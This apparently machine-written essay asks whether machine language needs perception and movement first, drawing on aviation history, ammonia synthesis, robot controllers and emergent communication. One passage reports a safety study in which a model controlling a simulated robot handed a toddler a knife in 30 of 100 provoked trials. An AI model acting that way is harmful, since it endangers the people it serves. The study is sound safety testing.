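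Brains rarely fossilise, and the proposal describes how these changes could have happened but doesn't prove that they did. In a later commentary, the same three researchers argued that saving resources is the best explanation for changes in brain structure. Coombs and Trestman replied that this can't be the whole explanation, because layered visual areas would have been of little use without sharp eyes.

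If Barron and colleagues are right, complex abilities depend on how information flows, and perception and movement mattered because they gave animals a reason to improve that flow. Information might flow the same way in something other than an animal, for a different reason. Barron and colleagues note that ordinary computers can already modify their own programs, which is what "reflection" means in computer science. They leave open whether reflective information flow made language possible or the reverse.

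### From walking to planning

Another proposal is that evolution reused a specific part of the machinery for movement. An animal can reach for food faster if its brain predicts where a command will send the limb instead of waiting for sensory feedback. A system that makes such predictions is called an *internal model*. Schilling and Risse (2025), in *Cognition in motion*, argue that internal models first evolved to support actions like this and that brains could later reuse them for "higher cognitive functions".

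Planning is the clearest example. An animal that can run its model without moving its limbs can test an action and reject it if the predicted result is bad. Schilling and Cruse (2008), in *The evolution of cognition*, built an earlier version of this idea into the control system of a walking machine. One neural network predicted the results of movements, found the movement that would achieve a desired result, and combined information from different sensors. This let the machine plan by simulating its actions.

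The proposal is that planning reuses a model that first evolved for walking. This fits well with the requirement that a trait be useful when it first evolves, because the model helps an animal walk long before any animal plans with it. It also explains why planning would tend to come after movement if evolution ran again. But a working machine shows only that this reuse is possible, not that it happened in animals.

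In a commentary, Schilling and Risse argued that Coombs and Trestman's framework relied too much on vision and not enough on combining the senses. Coombs and Trestman agreed that combining the senses is important, but replied that many animals without complex brains also do it, so it can't explain why only three lineages evolved such brains. They added that an internal model can count as a trait only if researchers can detect it in an animal's behaviour.

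Barton and Barrett point out that psychologists have no agreed test for internal representations. This makes it hard to establish when planning began in any lineage, or whether it grew out of a model for movement. For example, New Caledonian crows select tools that they will need later, but researchers still disagree about whether the birds represent a future need.

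## Aircraft, wheels and other machines that did not copy nature

Even if evolution would always produce perception and movement before language, engineers might not have to follow that order. Aircraft don't flap their wings, and cars have no legs. People who think machines can have language without a body often cite these examples, so it matters exactly what the engineers left out.

### Flapping machines and fixed wings

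For centuries, people who wanted to fly tried to copy birds. Leonardo da Vinci sketched flapping wings in his notebooks, and Hayes and Ford (1995) report in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that a textbook on aircraft design still included the idea in 1911. They also mention an American patent, from about 1900, for a flying suit with feathered wings. They point out that copying made sense at the time because nobody knew how birds flew. Feathers, flapping or even the beak might have been essential.

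Flapping machines failed mainly because people are too weak. By one estimate, a fit person's muscles produce about a tenth as much power per kilogram as a bird's flight muscles. In 2010, however, a University of Toronto team flew a flapping aircraft that the pilot powered with his legs. It stayed up for about 20 seconds after a car towed it into the air.

A bird's wings provide both *lift*, the force that holds it up, and *thrust*, the force that pushes it forward. The English baronet George Cayley found it easier to give these jobs to different parts, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains. His first design, which he engraved on a silver disc in 1799, had a fixed wing for lift but kept a pair of flappers for thrust, according to *A History of Aerodynamics* (1997).

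Cayley, in *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), reasoned from large birds, which can skim along for some time without moving their wings. Air pushes at right angles to a tilted wing, so most of the push holds the bird up and a small part slows it down. If a wing tilted at an angle θ supports a weight *W*, the force needed to keep it moving is

*W* × tan θ

By Cayley's calculation, a force of only about 21 pounds (200 × 0.105) could keep a man and machine weighing 200 pounds in the air at a tilt of 6 degrees, although he counted only the wing's resistance.

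He had also weighed and measured many birds. A rook has about a square foot of wing for each pound of body and flies at about 34.5 feet per second, so he expected a 200-pound machine with 200 square feet of wing to need about the same speed. He built a glider that sailed down a hill, moving about three feet forward for each foot it fell. He lacked a light enough engine.

Cayley published these ideas after reading that a Viennese watchmaker, Jakob Degen, had raised himself into the air with flapping wings. The reports left out the balloon that supported most of Degen's weight, and Cayley took them as proof that a man could fly like a bird.

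The German engineer Otto Lilienthal studied storks and measured the lift of curved surfaces. In 1889 he published *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. From 1891 he made about 2,000 glides, steering by swinging his body. He still hoped to power his machines by flapping the wing tips. In 1896 a gust stopped his glider in the air, and he died after the fall.

### What the Wrights took from birds

Reading about Lilienthal got Wilbur and Orville Wright interested in keeping a glider balanced, according to a letter reproduced by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), Wilbur observed that birds balance so well that people don't notice the skill until they try to imitate it. Moravec later made much the same point about seeing and walking. Wilbur also compared learning to fly to learning to ride a difficult horse. He thought watching from a fence was safer,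 but getting on produced more good riders.

The Wright brothers controlled their machines partly by *wing warping*, twisting the two wings in opposite directions so that one side got more lift and the machine rolled. Accounts differ on where they got the idea. *The Wrights*, from the Library of Congress, traces it to a bicycle-tube box that Wilbur absent-mindedly twisted. But Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers* quotes a letter in which he described buzzards twisting their wing tips to turn.

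According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Orville later said he could think of nothing original that they had learned from birds. He compared it to learning magic from a magician, because observers can see how a trick works once they already know it. Both stories may be partly true, since a buzzard could have suggested twisting the wings and a box could have suggested how to build them to do so. Anyone who studies the brain to find out what language needs has the same difficulty, because it is hard to recognise the essential parts without already knowing what they do.

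The brothers worked in this order, which the handbook *Wright Brothers National Memorial, North Carolina* also follows:

| Date | What they built | What it was for, or what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | A kite | Testing wing warping |
| 1900 and 1901 | Two gliders | Learning to balance; the second had only about a third of the expected lift |
| Late 1901 | A wind tunnel | Measuring the lift and resistance of small model wings |
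| 1902 | A third glider | Hundreds of controlled glides |
| 1903 | An aircraft with an engine and propellers | A first flight of 120 feet on 17 December |

Part of the missing lift in 1901 was due to an error in an old measurement of air resistance, which watching birds could not have corrected. According to the 18th-century engineer John Smeaton, a flat plate of one square foot meets one pound of resistance at 21 feet per second. Cayley's own experiments put the speed at 23.6 feet per second, and the Wrights' later figure implies about 25.5. Resistance increases with the square of the speed, so if the Wrights' figure is right, Smeaton's overstates the resistance by nearly half ((25.5 ÷ 21)² ≈ 1.47).

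The Wrights added an engine only after they could control a glider. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, worked on power first. One of his unpiloted steam-driven models flew more than half a mile in 1896. His full-sized machine had an engine with roughly four times as much power per pound as the Wrights', but it fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. Something probably broke or caught during the launches, so the crashes don't prove that a pilot had to learn to glide first.

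The Wright brothers started with gliders mainly so that they would survive their mistakes while learning. Gliding slowly over soft sand let them make a mistake and try again. They had to survive each stage to attempt the next, which resembles the requirement of incremental fitness in evolution. Student pilots can skip this stage of the aeroplane's invention because they now usually start in powered aircraft, beside an instructor who can take over, but they still have to learn control because it is part of flying.

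### Wheels and the roads they need

Turing made a similar point about brains in "Intelligent Machinery" (1948). He wrote that engineers could build fairly accurate electrical models of nerves, but that this would be like putting a lot of work into cars that walked on legs instead of using wheels. Electronic circuits could already carry and store information, which he considered the essential properties of nerves.

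No animal has wheels that turn freely on an axle. Stephen Jay Gould thought wheels would work well but that animals had no way to grow them. Blood vessels can't cross a joint that keeps turning in the same direction, because they would twist until they broke. Richard Dawkins added that half a wheel is no use, so a lineage would have to pass through much less fit forms to get a whole one.

The biologist Michael LaBarbera argued in 1983 that most animals wouldn't benefit from wheels. A wheel can meet five to eight times as much resistance on firm soil as on concrete, and even more on sand. It may also be unable to climb a step taller than about 40 per cent of its height. LaBarbera thought living things have evolved to use rotation where it is practical, according to Science Musings' *The nature of the wheel is just not in our nature*. Bacteria swim with rotating tails, and a small crustacean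 that can't walk on land crosses hard beaches in Panama by somersaulting backwards.

If LaBarbera is right, engineers made the problem of moving over land easier by building roads, rather than solving it better than evolution had. After the Roman Empire's roads decayed in the Middle East and North Africa, people there largely gave up carts and used camels.

A car doesn't need legs, but it runs on roads that people with legs built. This is close to what inherited dependency means. Language models similarly learn from written language that people had already produced.

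### Ammonia without the enzyme

Chemistry provides another case. All living things need nitrogen, but most can't use nitrogen gas, because its atoms are tightly bound in pairs. Some bacteria use an enzyme called nitrogenase to break these pairs at ordinary temperatures and pressures and make ammonia, which plants can use.

The German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a different method in 1909, and Carl Bosch had it running in a factory by 1913. Modern plants pass nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst, usually at about 400 to 500°C and 150 to 250 times atmospheric pressure:

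N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

High pressure helps because four molecules of gas become two, which take up less space. Heat speeds up the reaction but reduces the share of the gas that becomes ammonia, so operators remove the ammonia and send the remaining gas through again. No cell could survive in the reactor. Chemists worked out the enzyme's structure only in the 1990s, about 80 years after the first factory opened.

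Even so, both methods use a catalyst that contains iron, and both need energy and a source of hydrogen. The bacteria work under mild conditions, but they use at least 16 molecules of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, to convert each molecule of nitrogen. Haber and Bosch did not need the enzyme, but they still had to break the bond between the nitrogen atoms.

### How researchers use the comparison

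Hayes and Ford discussed flight because they wanted AI researchers to stop trying to pass Turing's test of conversation. They argued that flight advanced rapidly once engineers stopped imitating birds and solved problems such as lift and stability one at a time. Ford (2019) repeated that imitation had misdirected AI, just as copying feathers and flapping had misdirected early aviation. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same comparison in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, observing that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons. More recently, Andrej Karpathy has suggested that language models may be to animals what planes are to birds.

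In 1809 Cayley noticed that birds' wings get more support than experiments with flat plates would predict, and he suspected that their curvature was the reason. His observation complicates Hayes and Ford's claim that the airfoil, the cross-section that gives a wing its lift, was not discovered in nature. *Brains, planes, blimps and algorithms* argues that planes resemble birds more than they resemble blimps, because the Wrights studied birds and kept the wing. The balloon, which carried people in 1783, departed further from nature, since no known animal flies by being lighter than air.

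Language models also weaken the case made by Hayes and Ford, who wrote that human conversation might always be beyond computers and advised against trying to reproduce it. These models learned to converse by imitating enormous amounts of human writing, though their designers copied the brain only loosely.

In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used flight to challenge a common argument that advanced AI must be far off because the brain has some important property that evolution took a long time to produce and engineers can't yet reproduce. He replied that evolution makes things complicated and efficient even when a simple, wasteful design would work. A brain ten times larger would need far more energy and make birth harder, so selection would favour clever ways of keeping it small whether or not intelligence required them. Anyone making the argument therefore has to show that the property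 is necessary and that engineers won't find it soon after they can build large enough networks.

He also compared the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He concluded that better engines determined the decade in which people first flew, and that insight and experiment determined who did it first, which fits Langley's failure with the better engine.

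Kokotajlo considered flight only weak evidence about AI. Another reason for caution is that flight may be easier than language to achieve in different ways. Powered flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas language apparently evolved once. But his main point also applies to perception and movement, since their long history and importance to the human brain don't show that language needs them.

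Brooks used flight to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, he imagined engineers from the 1890s who travel forward in time and spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747. They go home and copy what they saw, including the reclining seats and double-glazed windows. They make the seat frames from solid steel because they assume that weight can't be a problem if such a heavy aircraft can fly.

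For Brooks, reasoning and language were like the cabin, the parts of intelligence that people notice most. He thought researchers were copying them without understanding what supported them. The steel seats also show that parts built separately may not suit the whole. But the parable assumes that language is useless by itself, as a copied cabin is without the rest of the aircraft. A language model that has no body can still translate a letter or find a mistake in a program.

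### Mechanisms and prerequisites

A *mechanism* is one way of doing a job, while a *prerequisite* is something that every way of doing the job needs. Brooks and his opponents could agree about the whole history of aviation, because they disagree about which features of human intelligence are mechanisms, like flapping, and which are prerequisites, like lift.

| Job | Nature's mechanism | Engineers' mechanism | Prerequisites |
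|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained level flight by something heavier than air | Flapping wings | Fixed wings and propellers | Enough lift to balance the weight; enough thrust to balance the resistance |
| Travelling over land | Legs | Wheels | Support; a grip on the ground |
| Turning nitrogen into ammonia | Nitrogenase | Hot iron and high pressure | Energy; hydrogen; a way to break the bond |
| Using language | A brain that evolved to control a body | A network trained mostly on text | In dispute |

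Someone who believes in constitutive dependency would put sensorimotor competence in the last column, and someone who rejects it would put it in the second. Examples from other fields can't settle this disagreement, because they show only that engineers can replace some of nature's mechanisms, which hardly anyone denies.

The laws of motion require an aircraft in steady level flight to have lift equal to its weight, but they don't require feathers. Hayes and Ford hoped that the theory of computation would identify which features of the brain are essential to thinking, as aerodynamics had identified what is essential to flight. Nobody yet has a theory of language that separates essential features from incidental ones as clearly.

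### The cases that people leave out

People who cite aircraft and wheels choose cases in which ignoring nature worked, and seldom mention failures such as artificial blood. Fluosol, a blood substitute that American regulators approved in 1989, carried oxygen in fluorine compounds instead of haemoglobin, the protein that carries it in red blood cells. Few doctors adopted it, its manufacturer stopped making it in 1994, and hospitals still rely on donated blood.

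A fair test would start from a list of natural abilities that engineers have tried to reproduce, chosen without regard to how the attempts turned out. Kokotajlo said he would like to see such an investigation. AI Impacts, a research group, began a general comparison of natural and engineered solutions, but its project description includes no results yet.

Copying nature has also worked. In research that began in the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex of cats that responded to edges at a particular angle in a small part of the scene. Other neurons responded to such an edge anywhere within a slightly larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers modelled on these two kinds of neuron. Later networks based on this design, called *convolutional networks*, detect the same small patterns all over an image and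 combine them into larger ones. In 2012 one of them won a contest to name the objects in photographs. Its five best guesses left out the correct name for 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best team.

The copy was only partial, because engineers trained these networks by a method that brains probably don't use. Since 2020, researchers have matched the results of these networks with others that have much less of this structure built in, when trained on enough pictures. The design borrowed from the cat was therefore very useful for recognising objects, but not necessary.

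Aircraft still fall short of birds in some ways. According to AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*, an albatross moves each kilogram about two to eight times as far as a Boeing 747 does on the same energy. The Wrights' first aircraft was at least 20 times worse than the albatross by the group's figures, but it could still fly because its builders could supply the fuel it needed.

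Hayes and Ford also doubted that an aircraft would ever land on a branch. In 2021, a century after aircraft first crossed oceans, engineers at Stanford University described a small drone that could do it, with legs modelled on a peregrine falcon's.

### An order that engineers did skip

Replacing a mechanism isn't the same as skipping an order. A precedent for machines that have language before perception and movement would have to meet four conditions:

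- Evolution produced one ability before another, preferably every time the later one appeared.
- There is some reason to think that evolution built the later ability out of the earlier one.
- A machine has the later ability without the earlier one.
- No person or animal supplies the earlier ability on the machine's behalf.

Wheels don't meet the first condition, because no animal evolved them before or after legs. Factory-made ammonia doesn't meet it either, because the factory process replaced an enzyme, not an earlier ability. The Wrights kept the sequence from gliding to powered flight, so their example doesn't help.

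The closest parallel to language without perception and movement is flight without walking. The ancestors of all four groups of flying animals could almost certainly walk or climb before they could fly. Wings evolved three times from front limbs once used for walking, in birds, bats and pterosaurs. Yet aircraft flew decades before any machine could walk well over rough ground. The Wrights' machine had a pilot who could see and balance, but Langley's 1896 model flew with nobody on board and could neither see nor walk.

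Aircraft are a counterexample to the general rule that a machine needs whatever evolution used as a starting point, but they don't show that language is another exception. Nobody had a good reason to think that flying depends on walking, because air flows over a wing in the same way whatever the wing evolved from. The symbol grounding argument gives a specific reason to think that words depend on perception, so it needs a separate answer.

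Arithmetic is more like language than flying is. It too appeared only in a lineage that could already see and move. But in the 1640s Blaise Pascal built a mechanical calculator that could add without perceiving anything. Hayes and Ford recall that it astonished European scholars. The machine meets the third condition easily but fails the fourth. Pascal designed it to help his father with tax accounts, and it didn't need to recognise coins because a person counted the money first and set the dials.

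## The order in which machines have acquired abilities

Pascal's calculator could add up money only after a person had counted the coins. A language model also relies on people, since they wrote the text it learned from, but it produces its own replies in a conversation. Every other user of language has come from a lineage that could see and move first, so machines are the first case in which language could have come before perception and movement.

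### From chess to laundry

| Ability | When | What the machines could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2015 | Networks made fewer errors on a standard test than a practised person |
| Go | 2016 | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Se-dol |
| Fluent writing | 2020 | GPT-3 wrote short news articles that readers could hardly tell from human ones |
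| Driving with nobody at the wheel | 2020 in part of Phoenix; several cities by 2026 | Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week |
| Advanced mathematics | 2025 to 2026 | Models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, then helped prove famous conjectures |
| Chores in an unfamiliar home | Not yet reliable | Humanoid robots completed 56 per cent of trials |

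Park (2026) recalls in *If AI can find the answers, what's left for us* that Lee lost four of his five games and later retired. Machines took longer to become good at mathematics, but then improved very fast. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

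Automated driving is further along than automated household work. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

Computers recognised objects before they wrote well, and the first driverless taxis open to the public appeared in the same year as GPT-3, so machines did not acquire abilities in the reverse of evolution's order. But these were separate machines, and GPT-3 made no use of the taxis' abilities. To test whether language depends on perception and movement, we need to know what a single system could do.

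### Models that had only read

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text alone. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at the company asked people whether short news articles were written by GPT-3 or a human. The participants were right about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Conversation is a harder test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people exchange messages for five minutes with another person and a machine at the same time, then decide which was which. One of the machines, Meta's Llama 3.1, takes in and produces only text. When instructed to play a particular character, it passed for the human in 56 per cent of its conversations.

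Text was also enough for difficult reasoning. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, another text-only model, which reached a gold-medal score on that year's Olympiad problems.

Most leading models are now also trained on pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4 accepted them in 2023, and Google trained its first Gemini models, released the same year, on text, images, sound and video together. The proofs of 2026 are less useful as evidence here because the models behind them were probably trained on pictures too.

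The text-only models refute constitutive dependency. Llama could answer sentences that nobody had written before, although it had never perceived or moved a physical object. If it had needed senses, we would expect it to fail at language in ways that only cameras or hands could fix, such as muddling words for things it had never seen. Text carries a good deal of the information that senses would provide. For example, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that text-only models arranged colour words in roughly the way that people perceive the colours. Denying that Llama understands what it writes repeats the "schminks" reply and no longer predicts any mistake that Llama will make.

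Llama's success has no bearing on developmental dependency, which is about children, or on evolutionary dependency, which is about natural selection. It is also what we would expect if inherited dependency is true.

### Robots in other people's homes

In September 2026 the American company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They finished the whole task in 237 of 420 trials, according to ifeng's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

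The robots did much worse without training on the company's recordings of human behaviour, completing only 9 per cent of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Figure is spending heavily on such recordings, paying people to film themselves doing chores (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*).

Machines can do worse in new homes even in simulation. *HomeLoop* (2026) describes a test in which a language model, Gemma, controlled a simulated robot and household devices. Gemma passed 42 per cent of the tasks in ten new homes, compared with 60 per cent of the same tasks in the main test house. A simple program written for the purpose could do all of them, so none was impossible. In one task, a resident was cooking, and Gemma switched off the stove in seven of the eight new homes where it attempted the task.

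Machines can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. They still can't reliably make a bed, and a ten-year-old would do better than they do at most tasks of this kind.

### Controllers that learned words first

The robots that come closest to general competence mostly learned language before they learned to move. Engineers call their controllers *vision-language-action models*. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) and *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describe the usual way to make one:

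1. Start with a network that has already learned from text and pictures on the web.
2. Train it further on recordings of robots, each consisting of an instruction, camera images and the movements that the robot made.
3. Refine it with high-quality demonstrations of the tasks it will have to do.

Google's RT-2, from 2023, uses the same network to produce words and movements. Its designers divided each part of a movement, such as how far the hand goes to the left, into 256 levels, and the network predicts the level as it would predict the next word. Later controllers, such as π0, add a separate part that produces smooth movements directly.

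If language had to rest on movement, this would be a strange way to build a robot. Researchers have tested whether the first step helps by leaving it out. *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports results for three networks, each trained once from a pretrained start and once from random values, with the same robot data and settings:

| Network | Tasks completed in a row, out of 5: pretrained | From scratch | Success on a second test: pretrained | From scratch |
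|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9 | 1.4 | 48% | 16% |
| Second | 4.1 | 1.8 | 47% | 18% |
| Third | 3.5 | 1.1 | 55% | 15% |

Both tests took place in simulation. Other teams got similar results. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026), performance fell by more than 20 per cent on every test when the network started from scratch. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also found that networks did much worse when they started with random weights, and that stronger pretrained networks generally made better controllers. *VLM4VLA*, however, found that a network's general ability was a poor guide to how well it controlled a robot.

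It is less clear that the benefit comes from language. These networks had been trained on millions of pictures, and *VLM4VLA* identifies the visual part of the network as the main limit on performance. *LA4VLA* (2026) left images out of the first stage of training. Its networks learned to predict a robot's movements from an instruction and the position of the robot's joints, and this made them better controllers once images were added. But that training paired words with movements, so the networks weren't learning from words alone.

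Machel Reid, Yutaro Yamada and Shixiang Gu ran a purer test in 2022. They took a network trained only on Wikipedia and trained it further on recordings of video games and simulated walking machines. It learned three to six times as fast as a network without the Wikipedia training. The following year, Zecheng Wang and colleagues got gains at least as large by replacing Wikipedia with meaningless sequences from a simple random process, so the benefit apparently didn't come from the content of the articles.

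Pretraining on text and pictures clearly helps machines learn to move, though nobody has yet shown how much of the help comes from the text. These machines learned language before movement, which reverses the evolutionary order. Robots don't need language to move, since Brooks's Genghis walked without any, but training on words and pictures first was the easier way to build one that could do many things.

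### A language model at the controls

In September 2026 people found that GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a very good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested this properly on 42 simulated tasks. Astra received three camera views and the position of the robot's arms, and chose where each hand should go next. Ordinary software then worked out how to bend the joints. Astra succeeded in 22.5 per cent of trials, more than any of 40 controllers that other teams had trained specifically for robots. The best of those managed 19.3 per cent. (Astra did have one advantage, a written description of each task and how it was scored.)

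The average hides a sharp split. These are some of the tasks with the largest differences:

| Task | Astra | Best trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits to make the largest number | 60% | 5% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Stack blocks as a sentence describes | 40% | 3% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 79% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59% |

Astra did well on tasks that were hard to plan but badly on tasks that were hard to carry out. In the tower task, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 40 per cent of trials on real robots. It reliably picked things up and put them down, but it failed every trial of some tasks that required precise alignment. *VICTR* (2026) likewise describes Astra as a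 capable planner that still falls behind specialised controllers in physical execution.

Astra is also extremely slow at controlling a body. In one experiment in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), moving a simulated humanoid for 30 seconds took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. The researchers had to pause the simulation while Astra worked, whereas a real body would have fallen over long before the first answer arrived.

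The result for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, is perhaps more informative. It was fluent too, but with the same cameras and software it succeeded in only 0.9 per cent of the trials that Zhang and colleagues ran. Fluency alone therefore doesn't give a machine sensorimotor competence. Something else changed between GPT-5.5 and Astra, but outsiders don't know what, because OpenAI hasn't published a full account of what Astra learned from.

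Language models have rapidly become better at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two of them, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, above every specialised controller. Language models that are better at programming usually control robots better, but Astra's odds of outscoring a rival are about nine times what its programming scores would predict. Playground, which evaluates robot controllers, suspects that the companies behind these models have fine-tuned them for robots. The best model still finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on real robots, and each takes about half an hour and costs about $115. If progress continued for a year at the pace since September, the best model would finish nine in ten.

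A model can also respond well to a written description of a situation but fail to recognise the same situation when it has to perceive it. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, described six everyday situations to Claude models in writing, and the models nearly always responded well. They then had the models control a simulated robot in the same situations. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

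### Ghosts

All these systems were first trained on human writing. Someone who accepts that Llama has language can therefore argue that all of it came from creatures that could see and move.

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving, largely agrees with this description but doesn't regard it as a defect. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that AI companies are building "ghosts or spirits" instead of animals. Evolution gave a newborn zebra most of what it needs to run after its mother within minutes. Engineers can't repeat that process, so they train networks to imitate documents from the internet. Karpathy calls this "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a machine enough to start learning by trial and error.

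Karpathy himself once tried to do without that starting point. At OpenAI he worked on a project called Universe, in which agents had to learn to use web pages by trying out the keyboard and mouse. The agents succeeded too rarely to learn anything. Engineers now build such agents on top of language models, and Karpathy concluded that "you have to get the language model first". Here action depends on language, the reverse of what Brooks proposed, though the action takes place on a screen and not in the physical world.

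Karpathy also thought these models were poor at anything far from what is on the internet. The mathematics of 2026 is evidence against that, since nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to imitate.

Sutton thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. He told Patel that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that one can ask a model what it expects. Sutton replied that it would answer, but would not be surprised or change if the answer was wrong. He also said that a model has no goal, so nothing makes one response right and another wrong. An infant waves its arms and sees what happens, without copying anyone.

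Part of this is out of date. Companies now train models extensively on problems with checkable answers, so the models' outputs can be right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues also saw Astra detect and correct a movement that had gone wrong. But the network's weights stayed fixed throughout, so Astra would carry nothing it learned into the next trial. And a controller that topples the tower it is building does seem bad at predicting what will happen.

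### Learning from video first

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks and won the 2018 Turing Award, left Meta to found AMI Labs on a similar conviction. According to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that understanding language "turns out to be easy" for machines but understanding the real world does not. He added that AI can prove theorems, while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reports the same event.

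LeCun therefore accepts that machines acquired language first. He argues that they won't acquire the other abilities from text, and that they need a *world model*, a system that predicts how the world will change if the machine takes a particular action. The predictive network that Schilling and Cruse gave their walking machine was a small version of such a model.

One of his arguments compares quantities of data. A young child learns more from watching the world than a chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026) summarises it in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In his talks, LeCun has assumed that a child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

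16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 115 trillion bytes

A large language model might learn from 30 trillion word fragments of about 3 bytes each, or 90 trillion bytes. Reading that much text would take a person thousands of lifetimes, yet a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone.

But children born blind receive none of those 115 trillion bytes, and they still learn to talk and reason. Most of what reaches the eyes is also repetition, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. The comparison shows that video is plentiful, which matters to engineers who are running out of text, but not that intelligence has to come from video.

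The evidence from robots is more favourable to him. In 2025 his former team at Meta trained the network V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It succeeded 65 to 80 per cent of the time at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new surroundings. Figure's improvement from 9 to 56 per cent also came from recordings of human behaviour. But controllers that start from video also struggle with jobs that have several stages. The one in *ZimaBlue* (2026) closed a simulated fridge in 96 per cent of trials but packed identical lunches in only 6 per cent.

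In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that general intelligence probably requires a body. They point out that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have one. But those examples all evolved, so we can't use them to distinguish what intelligence needs from what survival needs. The group allows that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and suggests that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. Nobody could test that suggestion unless the two kinds behaved differently.

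### Signals that machines invent

Machines have sometimes stopped needing the human records they first learned from. AlphaGo first learned from games between people. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. If machines could also learn language without human records, inherited dependency would be false.

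No rule determines what a word means in the way that the rules of Go determine who has won, so researchers give several networks a task in which they do better if they communicate. In a 2017 experiment by Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni, one network was given two pictures, with the target identified, and sent a single symbol to a second network, which had to pick the target. Both networks were rewarded if the second chose correctly, and they soon came to use symbols that worked.

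Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni showed in 2018 that networks trained in this way could also play successfully with pictures of random noise. The networks' symbols evidently stood for some low-level difference between images, not for objects such as dogs or chairs.

Getting networks to combine symbols is harder. Satwik Kottur and colleagues (2017) used objects that were just lists of a shape, a colour and a style, so the networks perceived nothing. One network had to find out two of an object's properties by questioning the other. When the answering network had plenty of symbols, it used a separate one for each object. It began to use one symbol for each property only after the researchers cut its vocabulary to four symbols and stopped it from remembering its earlier answers. In a simulation by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel (2018), agents that could move around produced short strings naming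 an action, a place and the agent that should go there, but again under pressure to keep the vocabulary small.

These codes also differ from human languages in how long their messages are. People use short words for common things, but in a 2019 study by Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues, the networks gave the most common items the longest messages because the task did not penalize long messages.

None of this is language in the sense used here. The agents can express only what the designer's game requires, and they cannot discuss an earlier game or explain a new symbol using old ones. Kottur's networks are still weak evidence against inherited dependency, because they combined symbols without any contact with a physical world. But a code for a few dozen lists is too far from a language to refute the claim. It is also unclear how a community of agents with no surroundings would come to have much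 to communicate.

### What the writing leaves out

Even if inherited dependency is true, it hardly restricts anyone who wants to build a machine that talks, because the writing such a machine needs already exists and a company can copy it for almost nothing.

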